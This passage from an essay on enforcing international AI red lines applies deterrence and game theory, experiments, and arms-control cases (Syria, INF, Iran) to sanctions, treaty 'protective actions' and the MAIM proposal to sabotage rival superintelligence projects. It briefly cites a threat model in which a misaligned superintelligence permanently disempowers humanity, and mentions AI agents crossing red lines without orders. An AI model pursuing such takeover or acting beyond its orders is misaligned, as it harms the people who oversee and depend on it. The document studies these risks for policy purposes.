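If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, part of a proposed treaty against superintelligence, goes much further than the law of countermeasures. The treaty appears on the website of a 2025 book, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like today's techniques would lead to human extinction. The article would let any member take "necessary and proportionate" protective actions against a state or other actor that is developing superintelligence or is about to, including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. It can allow force, which countermeasures cannot, because its legal basis is self-defense.

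Protective actions are meant as a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state must publish what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the treaty's inspectorate certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once the violator has verifiably given up its chips. The treaty's executive council then reviews whether the action was proportionate, and members can act against a state that went too far.

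The published stopping conditions serve the same purpose as marginal deterrence, because they let the violator see what it can still save by giving in. The draft treaty uses "proportionate" differently from Article 51 of the 2001 articles. Article 51 requires a response to match an injury that has already happened, while the draft treaty requires it to match what is needed to prevent the forbidden activity. Under the treaty, a small project could therefore justify a military strike if nothing milder would stop it.

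The order of steps is also weakest when it matters most, as a project nears success. Little time would be left for sanctions, so the project would count as an emergency and the enforcer could go straight to force. An actor that expects this has a reason to hide its project until it is nearly finished. Members promise not to treat protective actions as provocations, but the treaty also allows action against non-members, which have made no such promise and may retaliate.

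### Small punishments as warnings

In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied heavily on threatening massive nuclear retaliation, even against limited attacks. According to the political scientist Zagare, much of today's thinking about limited conflict grew out of theorists' dissatisfaction with that policy. If the only available response is enormous, a rival may doubt that it will follow a minor violation.

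Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, modeled a strategy in which a state inflicts limited damage to make its threat of further punishment more believable. In brinkmanship, by contrast, a state pressures its rival by raising the risk of an all-out exchange. Powell treats the contest as a series of bargaining moves between states that lack full information about each other. In a later chapter, *The strategy of limited retaliation*, Powell describes limited options as a bridge between doing too much and doing too little.

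The following example uses invented numbers and a much simpler game than Powell's. A government will gain 100 if it finishes a forbidden AI project and lose 100 if the enforcer carries out its full response in time. It will stop only if it thinks the full response is at least 50% likely. It currently thinks there is a 30% chance that the enforcer is resolute enough to carry out that response, so it continues the project.

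The enforcer then suspends a trade deal and loses 5 by doing so. A resolute enforcer always takes this step. An irresolute one, which would never carry out the full response, might take it as a bluff, because it would gain 20 if the project stopped. The government would learn that the enforcer was resolute if irresolute enforcers never bluffed, and would learn nothing if they always did. In equilibrium, an irresolute enforcer bluffs 43% of the time, which brings the government's estimate of the chance that the enforcer is resolute to exactly 50%. The government gives in a quarter of the time, so the expected gain from bluffing is 5, equal to the loss from suspending the deal.

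| | No limited step available | Step costs the enforcer 5 | Step costs the enforcer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government stops after the step | | 25% | 50% |
| Overall chance of the full response | 30% | 22.5% | 15% |

A limited step makes the full response less likely, especially when the step hurts the enforcer. A step that did the enforcer no harm would not change the government's mind, because an enforcer unwilling to go further would take it too. For AI red lines, this favors sanctions with a visible cost at home, such as a ban on profitable chip sales, over a statement of concern.

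The example leaves out how the violator might respond. The violator can retaliate on a small scale to show its resolve, and then each side has to escalate or admit it was bluffing. The danger is greatest when both are uncertain about the other and each thinks one more step will end the dispute. That is one reason to start small, and Powell's equilibria suggest that states prefer relatively small, less destructive options.

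Powell's account is compatible with Baliga and colleagues' finding that a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because his mild response deters through the punishment that may follow it, while theirs replaces that punishment. If an enforcer always stops after the first mild step, its rivals will eventually learn to expect no further punishment.

### How long to punish when signals can be wrong

When a response lasts for months, the enforcer has to decide when to end it. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in a cartel whose members have agreed to keep output low. The firms can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls when someone cheats but also when demand is weak. In their solution, a price below a certain level sets off a price war of fixed length, after which the firms return to the agreement. The prospect of a price war deters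 cheating, so the wars that do break out follow weak demand.

An AI agreement with unreliable monitoring could work in the same way. Suppose two governments each gain 2 from every month in which both comply, and nothing from a month without the agreement. A government that cheats for a month gains an extra 5. Monitoring raises an alarm in half of months with a violation and in 5% of months without one. After an alarm, both governments suspend the agreement for a fixed period and then resume it.

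If both governments comply, a false alarm occurs every 20 months on average. With eight-month suspensions, the agreement is in force for 20 of every 28 months and is worth an average of 1.43 a month to each government. A government therefore loses about 11.4 from a suspension. Cheating makes a suspension 45 percentage points more likely, so the expected loss from cheating is 5.1, just above the gain of 5.

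| Length of suspension | Average monthly value of the agreement to each side | Expected loss from one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.67 | 3.0 |
| 8 months | 1.43 | 5.1 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 6.8 |
| 24 months | 0.91 | 9.8 |
| Permanent | 0 in the long run | 18.0 |

Eight months is the shortest suspension that deters cheating. A longer one would only do more harm, because in this example nobody cheats and every suspension follows a false alarm. A permanent suspension is the most wasteful, since the first false alarm would end an agreement that both sides had kept. But the governments cannot regularly skip suspensions when they feel sure that the alarm was false, because cheating would then become worthwhile again.

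More accurate monitoring allows shorter suspensions. If false alarms fell from 5% to 1%, a six-month suspension would be enough to deter violations, and the agreement would be in force 94% of the time. An enforcer that acts against only one side could also reduce the waste by compensating actors it wrongly punished, as Stigler thought the justice system should in principle reimburse acquitted people for their defense costs.

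### What happens in experiments with errors

Two experiments tested how people punish when signals are unreliable. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After every round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players could see what their partner had done but not what the partner had meant to do. A government attacked by an AI agent acting without orders is in a similar position, because it knows the harm is real but not whether anyone intended it.

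When the benefit was 3 points, too low for any cooperative strategy to be stable, players cooperated 32% of the time. When it was higher, they cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time. Errors made them more patient. With a benefit of 8 points, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 66% of cases, compared with 42% in sessions without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues then calculated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies people used.

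| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperate | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Stop for good after three rounds in a row with a defection | 1.79 | 29.23 |
| Punish once after each defection | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Punish once after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Defect first, then punish once after two defections in a row | 1.93 | 29.73 |

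When cooperation was valuable, permanent punishment after a single defection earned about a fifth less than punishment after two in a row. When cooperation brought little net benefit, waiting for a second defection did badly and never cooperating did best. Waiting can also be exploited, because a player who knows that a first defection will go unpunished can defect once and cooperate afterwards. Nobody in the experiment seems to have done so, but a government with a staff of analysts probably would. With a benefit of 4 points, the best strategy of this kind would have earned about 5% more than the best cooperative one. An enforcer that intends to overlook first violations should therefore not announce it.

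*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, and that attempt succeeded.

Participants in that experiment could punish only by no longer cooperating. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) let participants impose a separate penalty and varied its strength. In the study, 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three. Each round, everyone received 20 tokens and either kept them all or put them all into a common pot, which paid every member 10 points per contribution. Each member earned 30 points if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did.

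In half of the sessions, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing to the others as a refusal. A real refusal always appeared correctly, so there were false alarms but no missed violations. In some sessions, members could then spend points to take points from each other. Each point spent took away 3 points under regular punishment, which had a limit on the total, or 6 points under strong punishment, which had no limit.

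| | No punishment | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution out of 20, accurate records | 5.59 | 12.40 | 17.61 |
| Average contribution out of 20, 10% false alarms | 4.04 | 9.60 | 16.04 |
| Earnings per round, accurate records | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| Earnings per round, 10% false alarms | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |

With accurate records, harsher punishment led to higher earnings. With false alarms, people under regular punishment earned less than people with no punishment, although they contributed more than twice as much. They spent more than twice as many points on punishment as groups with accurate records did, and this continued for all 50 rounds. Contributors who were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round. The evidence that regular punishment lowered earnings is mixed, since a regression on all the data found a statistically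 significant loss but a comparison of group averages could not rule out chance. Strong punishment led to about the same earnings as none, because the gains from extra cooperation roughly offset the damage from punishing.

A moderate penalty may not be proportionate. If it is too weak to change behavior, the enforcer will use it repeatedly, and each use risks punishing the innocent. An enforcer may do better to be more patient before responding and then use a penalty strong enough to work. Neither experiment tested that combination.

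The groups in Sydney also had no common rule for when to punish, and each member decided alone. In a later study, *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), groups decided by majority vote whether to punish a member. Voting raised cooperation and average earnings whether records were accurate or inaccurate, apparently in large part because it reduced punishment of people who had contributed. The draft superintelligence treaty lets any member act alone and has the executive council judge the action afterwards, which is faster than voting first but gives up this safeguard.

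### Penalties that a member will pay and stay

The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke argued in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) that even an enforcer with perfect information should often choose moderate penalties. Their main case was trade, where governments sign agreements without knowing what pressure their own industries will put on them in later years. If the penalty for a violation is trivial, governments will violate whenever a lobby asks. If it is very severe, a government under unusual pressure will leave the agreement, or foresee the problem and never sign. A moderate penalty deters ordinary violations but lets a government in a crisis break the rule, accept the penalty and remain a member.

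Suppose the rest of an agreement is worth 20 to a government. In ordinary times, the government could gain 5 from a secret violation, which the other members would detect half the time, so deterring it takes a penalty of at least 10. In a crisis, an open violation is worth 25. If the penalty is 15, the government violates, accepts the penalty and stays in the agreement, ending up with 30. If the penalty is 30, staying would give it only 15, so it violates and quits, ending up with 25. The other members can't enforce a penalty larger than the value of membership, because the government would quit instead. A penalty between 10 and 20 deters the secret violation and keeps the government in the agreement during the crisis.

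The objection is that a penalty a violator willingly pays becomes a price. The employer in the earlier example, which earns 100 from reading its workers' emotions and expects a fine of 30, is in effect paying for permission to break the law. This may be tolerable in trade, because a government can later lift a tariff and compensate the exporters it hurt, but a published price is a poor way to handle a rule meant to have no exceptions.

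An enforcer can do two things to discourage a state from accepting a moderate penalty and continuing the violation. It can require the violation to stop as well, as the law of countermeasures does, and it can raise the penalty for each repeat. Stigler argues for higher penalties on repeat offenders because a first offense may be almost accidental, while a longer record gives a better estimate of how inclined someone is to offend. A rising scale gives the benefit of the doubt to a state whose AI agent crosses a red line once, but not to a state whose agents do so every month.

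### When no limited response is enough

All of these reasons for restraint assume that the violator still has something to fear after the violation. In the example of the two governments, even permanent suspension produces an expected loss of only 18, because false alarms would have ended the agreement before long anyway, so no suspension could deter a violation worth 20. Downs and Rocke's moderate penalty also fails once a violation is worth so much that membership no longer matters. Repeated punishment works only if there is a next round, and a state that has gained a decisive lead that its rivals can never close can ignore their threats of later punishment.

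A response that arrives in time can still cancel the gain, but if the gain is 10,000 and the further loss is only 200, the enforcer would need to succeed 98% of the time to deter the violation. Making the response proportionate to the injury doesn't help either, because the injury may not appear until it is too late to respond. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity, after which nobody could impose a penalty.

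Their proposal sets the lines much earlier, so that it doesn't rely on a penalty at the last moment. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, less than some widely available models have already used, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. A company that exceeded this limit would still be far from superintelligence and would have gained little. An enforcer could confiscate the extra chips, and a fine or economic sanctions might be enough for anyone who resisted.

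Setting red lines early makes limited responses adequate only if those responses put the violator back where it started. A state may cross an early line to get closer to crossing the last one, and if it pays a fine but keeps its chips, it keeps that progress. Confiscating the chips removes this advantage. But the proposal also restricts research, and confiscation does not remove the advantage gained from research, because a lab keeps what it has learned.

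## What makes a threatened response believable

Confiscating a violator's chips takes back part of its gain, but the threat of confiscation deters only an actor that expects the enforcer to carry it out. The strategist Fred Iklé made this point about nuclear arms control in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", when negotiators were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He warned that a government that expected to be caught might still cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction of others.

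### What can follow detection

Iklé considered four kinds of reaction:

- World opinion may turn against the violator. Iklé expected little from this, because the public forgets quickly.
- The injured country may impose political and economic sanctions. These would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect other policies it cared about more.
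- It may take restorative military measures, which bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. Resuming its own nuclear tests is an example.
- It may take punitive military measures that go further, such as a larger arms buildup.

Iklé summed up the cheater's view of restorative measures as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the enforcer misses the violation, the cheater wins, and if the enforcer catches it, the cheater ends up where it would have been without cheating. In the formula for a timely response, *L* is then zero, so only certain detection deters. This conclusion assumes that the cheater never valued the agreement. The response in Gan's model is also restorative, but it deters because both countries prefer the pause to a race.

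Iklé thought punitive measures would deter better, but they require a "double sacrifice" from the enforcer, which has to spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race. An actor that doubts the enforcer will make these sacrifices has little reason to fear the threat.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, checked Iklé's pessimism against four decades of experience. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms control agreements, many with standing bodies to handle violations, and the UN Security Council could order sanctions or authorize force. Yet Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without regime change in the violating country.

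Roberts's explanation is largely political. A violation may threaten only the violator's neighbors, so Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear program, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Some governments found it easier to dispute American evidence than to act on it. The permanent members of the Security Council backed weapons inspections in Iraq for several years, until some came to care more about renewed oil trade. China would not accept sanctions on North Korea, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Most countries have no leading AI developer, so they might likewise leave others to enforce AI red lines.

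### Ability, interest and commitment

Credibility depends on the enforcer's ability, interest and commitment. Ability means having a response that the actor cannot block or easily absorb. The American threat to withhold H200 chips falls short on ability. Interest means that once a violation has happened, the enforcer is better off responding than letting it pass. Gan's threat to restart has to meet this condition. Commitment means anything the enforcer does beforehand to make it harder not to respond.

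"The Art of Commitment", a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, is mainly about convincing others that a threat would be carried out. Nobody doubted that the United States would defend California, but some Europeans doubted that it would defend France. Stationing American troops in Europe made the promise more believable. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed many of them, and any president would have had to respond.

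Loopholes weaken a commitment. The Western powers had clearly committed themselves to defending West Berlin, but their obligation to the city as a whole was ambiguous. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, they chose the interpretation that did not require them to tear it down.

A government can use the law to make it harder to back out of a threat. Schelling mentions a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to mobilize after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. A government enforcing AI red lines could pass a law that suspends a violator's chip licenses as soon as inspectors report a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but the government could not hold back if it suspected a false alarm.

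Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean a threat. They can tie their hands, for example with a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilizing troops, that they won't get back whatever happens later. A sunk cost does not make responding more attractive afterwards, but it suggests that the government cares about the issue. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

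Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilizing troops costs the government money whether or not it fights, and also improves its odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Bluffing is possible in this model. Stockpiling minerals imported from a rival would similarly cost a country money up front and reduce the harm it would suffer if it later imposed sanctions and the rival cut off supplies.

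### Why a smaller threat can be more believable

Schelling notes that tanks may not deter rioters because they "threaten too much". Few people expect the crew to crush a crowd or fire into it, so a mildly electric bumper protects the tank better than the threat of either.

The same thing could happen with an AI red line. Suppose a violation would bring an actor a gain of 30, and the enforcer is certain to detect it, but too late to take back the gain. The actor does not know how much the enforcer would mind letting the violation pass. It thinks any figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that the enforcer will respond if the figure exceeds the harm the response would do to the enforcer itself. Trade sanctions would harm the enforcer by 30, so the actor puts the chance of sanctions at 70%. A military strike could bring retaliation and would harm the enforcer by 90, so the actor puts the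 chance of a strike at 10%.

| Threatened response | Loss to the actor | Chance of response | Expected loss | Expected loss if backing down costs the enforcer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal protest | 5 | 99% | 5 | 5 |
| Trade sanctions | 60 | 70% | 42 | 54 |
| Military strike | 200 | 10% | 20 | 60 |

Only the threat of sanctions deters the actor at first, although a strike would hurt it more than three times as much. The protest is almost certain, but it is too small to deter the actor.

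In the last column, the enforcer has promised a response so publicly that it would lose 20 by backing down. This raises the chance of sanctions to 90% and the chance of a strike to 30%. Threatening a strike then deters slightly better than threatening sanctions. But if the actor violates the line anyway, perhaps because it does not believe the promise, the enforcer is three times as likely to carry out a strike. Limited responses need less commitment to be believable, which leaves the enforcer freer to reconsider.

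### Syria's chemical weapons

On August 20, 2012, President Obama said that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" moving around or being used in Syria's civil war would cross a red line for the United States. He did not say how the United States would respond. In June 2013 the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale and had killed 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the opposition more military support.

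On August 21, 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count, although other counts were much lower. Obama prepared a limited strike. Britain's House of Commons voted against taking part, and on August 31 Obama said he would ask Congress for authorization, which it seemed likely to refuse. Before Congress voted, the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and by June 2014 had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

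Obama's threat to strike Syria achieved more than the strike itself would have, because the planned strike would have left most of Syria's chemical weapons intact. The threat worked even though his hesitation had made a strike look less likely. Syria and Russia apparently thought the remaining risk was still worth avoiding.

The disarmament was incomplete. In April 2014, Syrian government forces began dropping chlorine, which Syria could legally keep for civilian uses but not use as a weapon. International investigators confirmed several of these attacks, and the United States did not respond with force. Syria had also kept or remade some sarin, which it used in Khan Shaykhun on April 4, 2017, killing more than 80 people. Three days later, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack came from. Syrian aircraft were flying from the base again within about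 a day.

On April 7, 2018, a chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people. The United States, Britain and France then hit three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons program with 105 missiles. Investigators have not confirmed any attack on that scale since. The United States accused Syria of one more chlorine attack, in May 2019, but did not strike in response.

The 2017 strike made a response more believable, but it also showed the Syrian government that a response might destroy only part of an air base. The larger strike in 2018 may have deterred further chemical attacks, but the end of the major attacks is weak evidence of this because the government had by then retaken the suburbs of Damascus and had less use for chemical weapons.

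### Russia's breach of the INF Treaty

The American inspectors at Votkinsk were checking compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which covered ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by 2008. According to US intelligence, Russia developed the missile by testing it first beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then at shorter ranges from a mobile launcher.

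The United States raised a suspected violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. It did not impose sanctions over the violation until December 2017, when it restricted trade with two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own. By then, according to American officials, Russia had deployed the missile in question, the 9M729. The other NATO members endorsed the accusation in December 2018, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. The treaty ended on August 2, 2019, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. Russia denied the violation throughout and accused the United States of violating the treaty.

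Several of Iklé's reasons for inaction apply here. The United States wanted to save the treaty, had other business with Russia, and had to persuade its allies without revealing how it knew about the violation. The main response was restorative, since the United States regained the right to build the same missiles. Russia lost the treaty's protection but kept the weapon it had already developed, and could now deploy it openly.

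This case is weak evidence on whether a proportionate response would have worked, because the United States hardly tried one while Russia was still testing. It does show how long a response can take even when the enforcer is confident of its evidence, since nine years passed between the first tests and the first sanctions. A forbidden AI project might take only months.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

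In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary Security Council resolution to restore the sanctions, so the negotiators made the sanctions return by default. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains that once a party to the deal reported a violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to extend the relief. A veto could block only that extension, which would bring the sanctions back.

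France, Britain and Germany triggered this "snapback" on August 28, 2025. Iran offered inspectors limited access to its enrichment sites, but the Europeans demanded full access, an account of some 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and direct talks between Iran and Washington. On September 19, a resolution to continue the relief received four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received only four votes, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

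The UN sanctions on Iran have been much harder to enforce than to reimpose. Russia and China maintain that the snapback was invalid and that all the sanctions ended on October 18, 2025, when the 2015 arrangements were due to expire. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Council could not agree on a chair for the committee that oversees the sanctions, and in April 2026 Russia and China rejected the candidates for the panel of experts that would track breaches. In September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. According to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), the United States now plans a monitoring panel outside the Council and says Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armored vehicles in late 2025.

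The sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance either. In July 2026 the IAEA said it could no longer fully monitor Iran's nuclear program. But the United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, five months after the sanctions returned, so nobody can say what the sanctions alone would have achieved.

The snapback avoided the problem that delayed the response to Russia, because no government had to assemble a majority in favor of acting, but it could not make other governments apply the sanctions. An automatic response would be harder to undermine if the enforcer controlled every step. For example, a country that makes advanced chips can stop its own sales, although smugglers and foreign competitors may still fill part of the gap.

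### Whether a record of backing down matters

Many of Obama's critics argued that his failure to strike Syria in 2013 encouraged Russia to seize Crimea the following year. Schelling's theory suggests why it might have. He thought American threats were interdependent, because the Soviet Union would stop believing a threat in one place if the United States failed to act on another elsewhere.

The political scientist Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by the rival's present power and interests, not by its past behavior. He studied what German leaders thought of Britain and France before the Second World War, and what American and British leaders thought of the Soviet Union in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Between 1958 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. Yet Western officials took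 his threats more seriously over time, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing. If Press is right, an enforcer should not carry out a response that harms its own interests merely to protect its reputation.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that crises are a poor sample for measuring what a reputation is worth, because a state with a strong reputation for standing firm will face fewer of them to begin with. They instead used data on many international disputes and found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges later.

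Their evidence is a correlation, so some states may both back down and attract challenges because of a weakness that the data do not capture. But both findings can be true. An actor in the middle of a crisis already knows a great deal about the enforcer's forces and interests, so the enforcer's past behavior may add little. An actor deciding whether to test an enforcer knows less, so that record may matter more.

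AI red lines are closer to the second situation. No government has a long record of enforcing them, and rivals can only guess how much a government cares about, say, a lab's move to 95% automation. Actors may therefore learn a lot from the first few responses. An enforcer can protect its reputation more easily by not announcing lines that it doesn't intend to enforce.

### When a coalition has to decide

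A coalition can share the harm of responding among its members, but its members must first agree to respond. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models four allies who vote on whether to retaliate. Each votes independently, based on its own evidence and willingness to act, and the attacker knows how many votes a response requires. As with any timely response, deterrence requires a chance of retaliation of at least *G*/(*G* + *L*).

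In one of Aambø's less favorable cases, each member has a 60% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 20% chance when there was no attack. Aambø's formula gives the results below. The last column shows the results with an added member that always votes no.

| Votes required out of four | Response to a real attack | Response by mistake | Response to a real attack if one member always votes no |
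|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 59% | 94% |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 65% |
| 3 | 48% | 3% | 22% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.2% | 0% |

If retaliation requires a unanimous vote, the innocent are almost never punished, but attackers rarely are either. With a 13% chance of retaliation, the threatened loss would have to be almost seven times the attacker's gain to deter an attack. If two votes were required, a loss of less than a quarter of the gain would be enough.

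Aambø tried seven ways of weighting the votes in 14 such cases. Equal votes with a threshold of two did best on average, and leaving the decision to one member did worst. The coalition responded to 92% of real attacks and 12% of false ones, excluding one case in which the members' votes were barely better than chance. At the 92% response rate, an attacker would need to gain about 11.5 times what it stood to lose for an attack to be worthwhile.

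This ranking treats a mistaken response and a missed one as equally bad. That may be reasonable for a suspension of chip sales, which the coalition can reverse, but not for sabotage. A coalition could therefore require two votes for sanctions and three for anything it cannot undo, which would make its limited responses the most believable.

The model probably makes coalitions look better than they are. Allies share intelligence, so their votes are not independent checks. Members in the model also vote honestly, but Russia's and China's votes on Iran followed their interests as well as their reading of the evidence. A coalition that enforced AI rules would include members who sell chips to the suspect or buy AI services from it.

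### Assurance that compliance will not be punished

An actor has less reason to comply if it thinks it might be punished anyway, whether because of a false alarm or because the enforcer might punish it despite knowing that it complied. Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only with an implicit promise not to shoot if the other person stops.

Suppose a violation is worth 100 to an actor, the response would cost it 200, and it expects a 60% chance of a response if it violates. Its expected loss of 120 exceeds its gain, so it complies. But if it also expects a 20% chance of being punished even if it complies, violating raises its expected loss by only 80, so it violates. The enforcer could therefore make its threat more believable and still fail to deter the violation, if the same actions made the actor less confident that complying would spare it.

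The United States has undermined its own assurances more than once. In the 1990s, Roberts writes, American leaders hinted that sanctions on Iraq would remain until Saddam Hussein was gone, even if inspectors found no banned weapons, so Saddam had little to gain by satisfying the inspectors. In 2018 President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year. The threat of snapback remained, but Iran had already lost much of the benefit of complying. In Syria, by contrast, the United States called off its strike in 2013 once the government agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

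Assurance may be harder with AI, because a state that gives up a project could fall permanently behind the state that demanded it do so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals, who might otherwise attack first, that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper identifies two main obstacles. A promise that binds the United States today may not bind it once AI has made it far stronger, and a later government may have different intentions.

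These obstacles weaken the methods that make threats credible. A president can promise restraint in public, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefits. Sunk costs are even less effective, because an aggressive state has more to gain from lulling its rivals than a restrained one does and would incur them just as readily.

Patell and Guest find more promise in costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But powerful AI might make a country so much richer that losing the chips would seem trivial, or strong enough to take them back by force. A state could also try to make aggression impossible, for example by building AI systems that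 refuse to help with it, but nobody can yet do this reliably or prove it to a rival.

They conclude that US restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Rivals are likely to be less certain, since they may doubt that AI can deliver such power, that the United States will get it first, or that it would want to use it against them. A modest increase in their confidence in US restraint could therefore be enough to stop them from attacking.

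## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government frightened enough of a rival's AI to attack it might do better to threaten the attack in advance, to deter the rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this kind of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as one part of a plan that also covers stopping dangerous AI from spreading and keeping up with competitors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

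Hendrycks and colleagues expect other powers to disable a rival's project as it nears superintelligence, because the rival could dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. A government that foresees this sabotage should see little point in starting such a project.

### Trigger, ladder and denial

The trigger is a rival's bid for dominance, with fully automated AI research as the main example. The responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage of the project, then open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis explains in the MIRI essay that escalating in steps gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the enforcer find out whether a mild measure is enough.

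Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to keep this contest stable. They propose that states discuss their red lines and likely responses, build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. States would also accept more transparency over time.

MAIM works mainly by denial. A country threatens to make a rival's AI project fail before it succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens devastating retaliation after an attack. Only the top of the ladder, where the targets are unrelated to AI, is purely punishment. Attribution is easier than it is for a cyberattack because the enforcer already knows who owns the project it is targeting. But sabotage can fail, so the probability *p* in the deterrence condition has to be the probability that the enforcer notices the project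 in time, decides to act, and succeeds.

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM describes how states will behave or how they should. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats MAIM as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM as both a forecast and a recommendation. They think states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that escalation ladders, talks and inspections would make the result less dangerous.

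The forecast depends on how much a lead is worth. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, because capabilities may advance without a sudden jump, a rival could steal the leading model, and nuclear forces could probably survive an AI-enabled first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automating AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. No lab is known to have done this, so neither side can cite an example. If a lead is worth less, the rival has less reason to cross the red line and the enforcer has less reason to risk a war to stop it.

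### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. They would watch chips, computing power and data centers, but a better algorithm or more efficient use of data could matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 because it needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models.

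Progress could also come too quickly for spies to follow, or take place in a dozen or more labs at once. Spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistook this for a race to superintelligence, it might sabotage an innocent project. If it missed a new model design, it might not act until it was too late. Arnold also worries about a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to attack.

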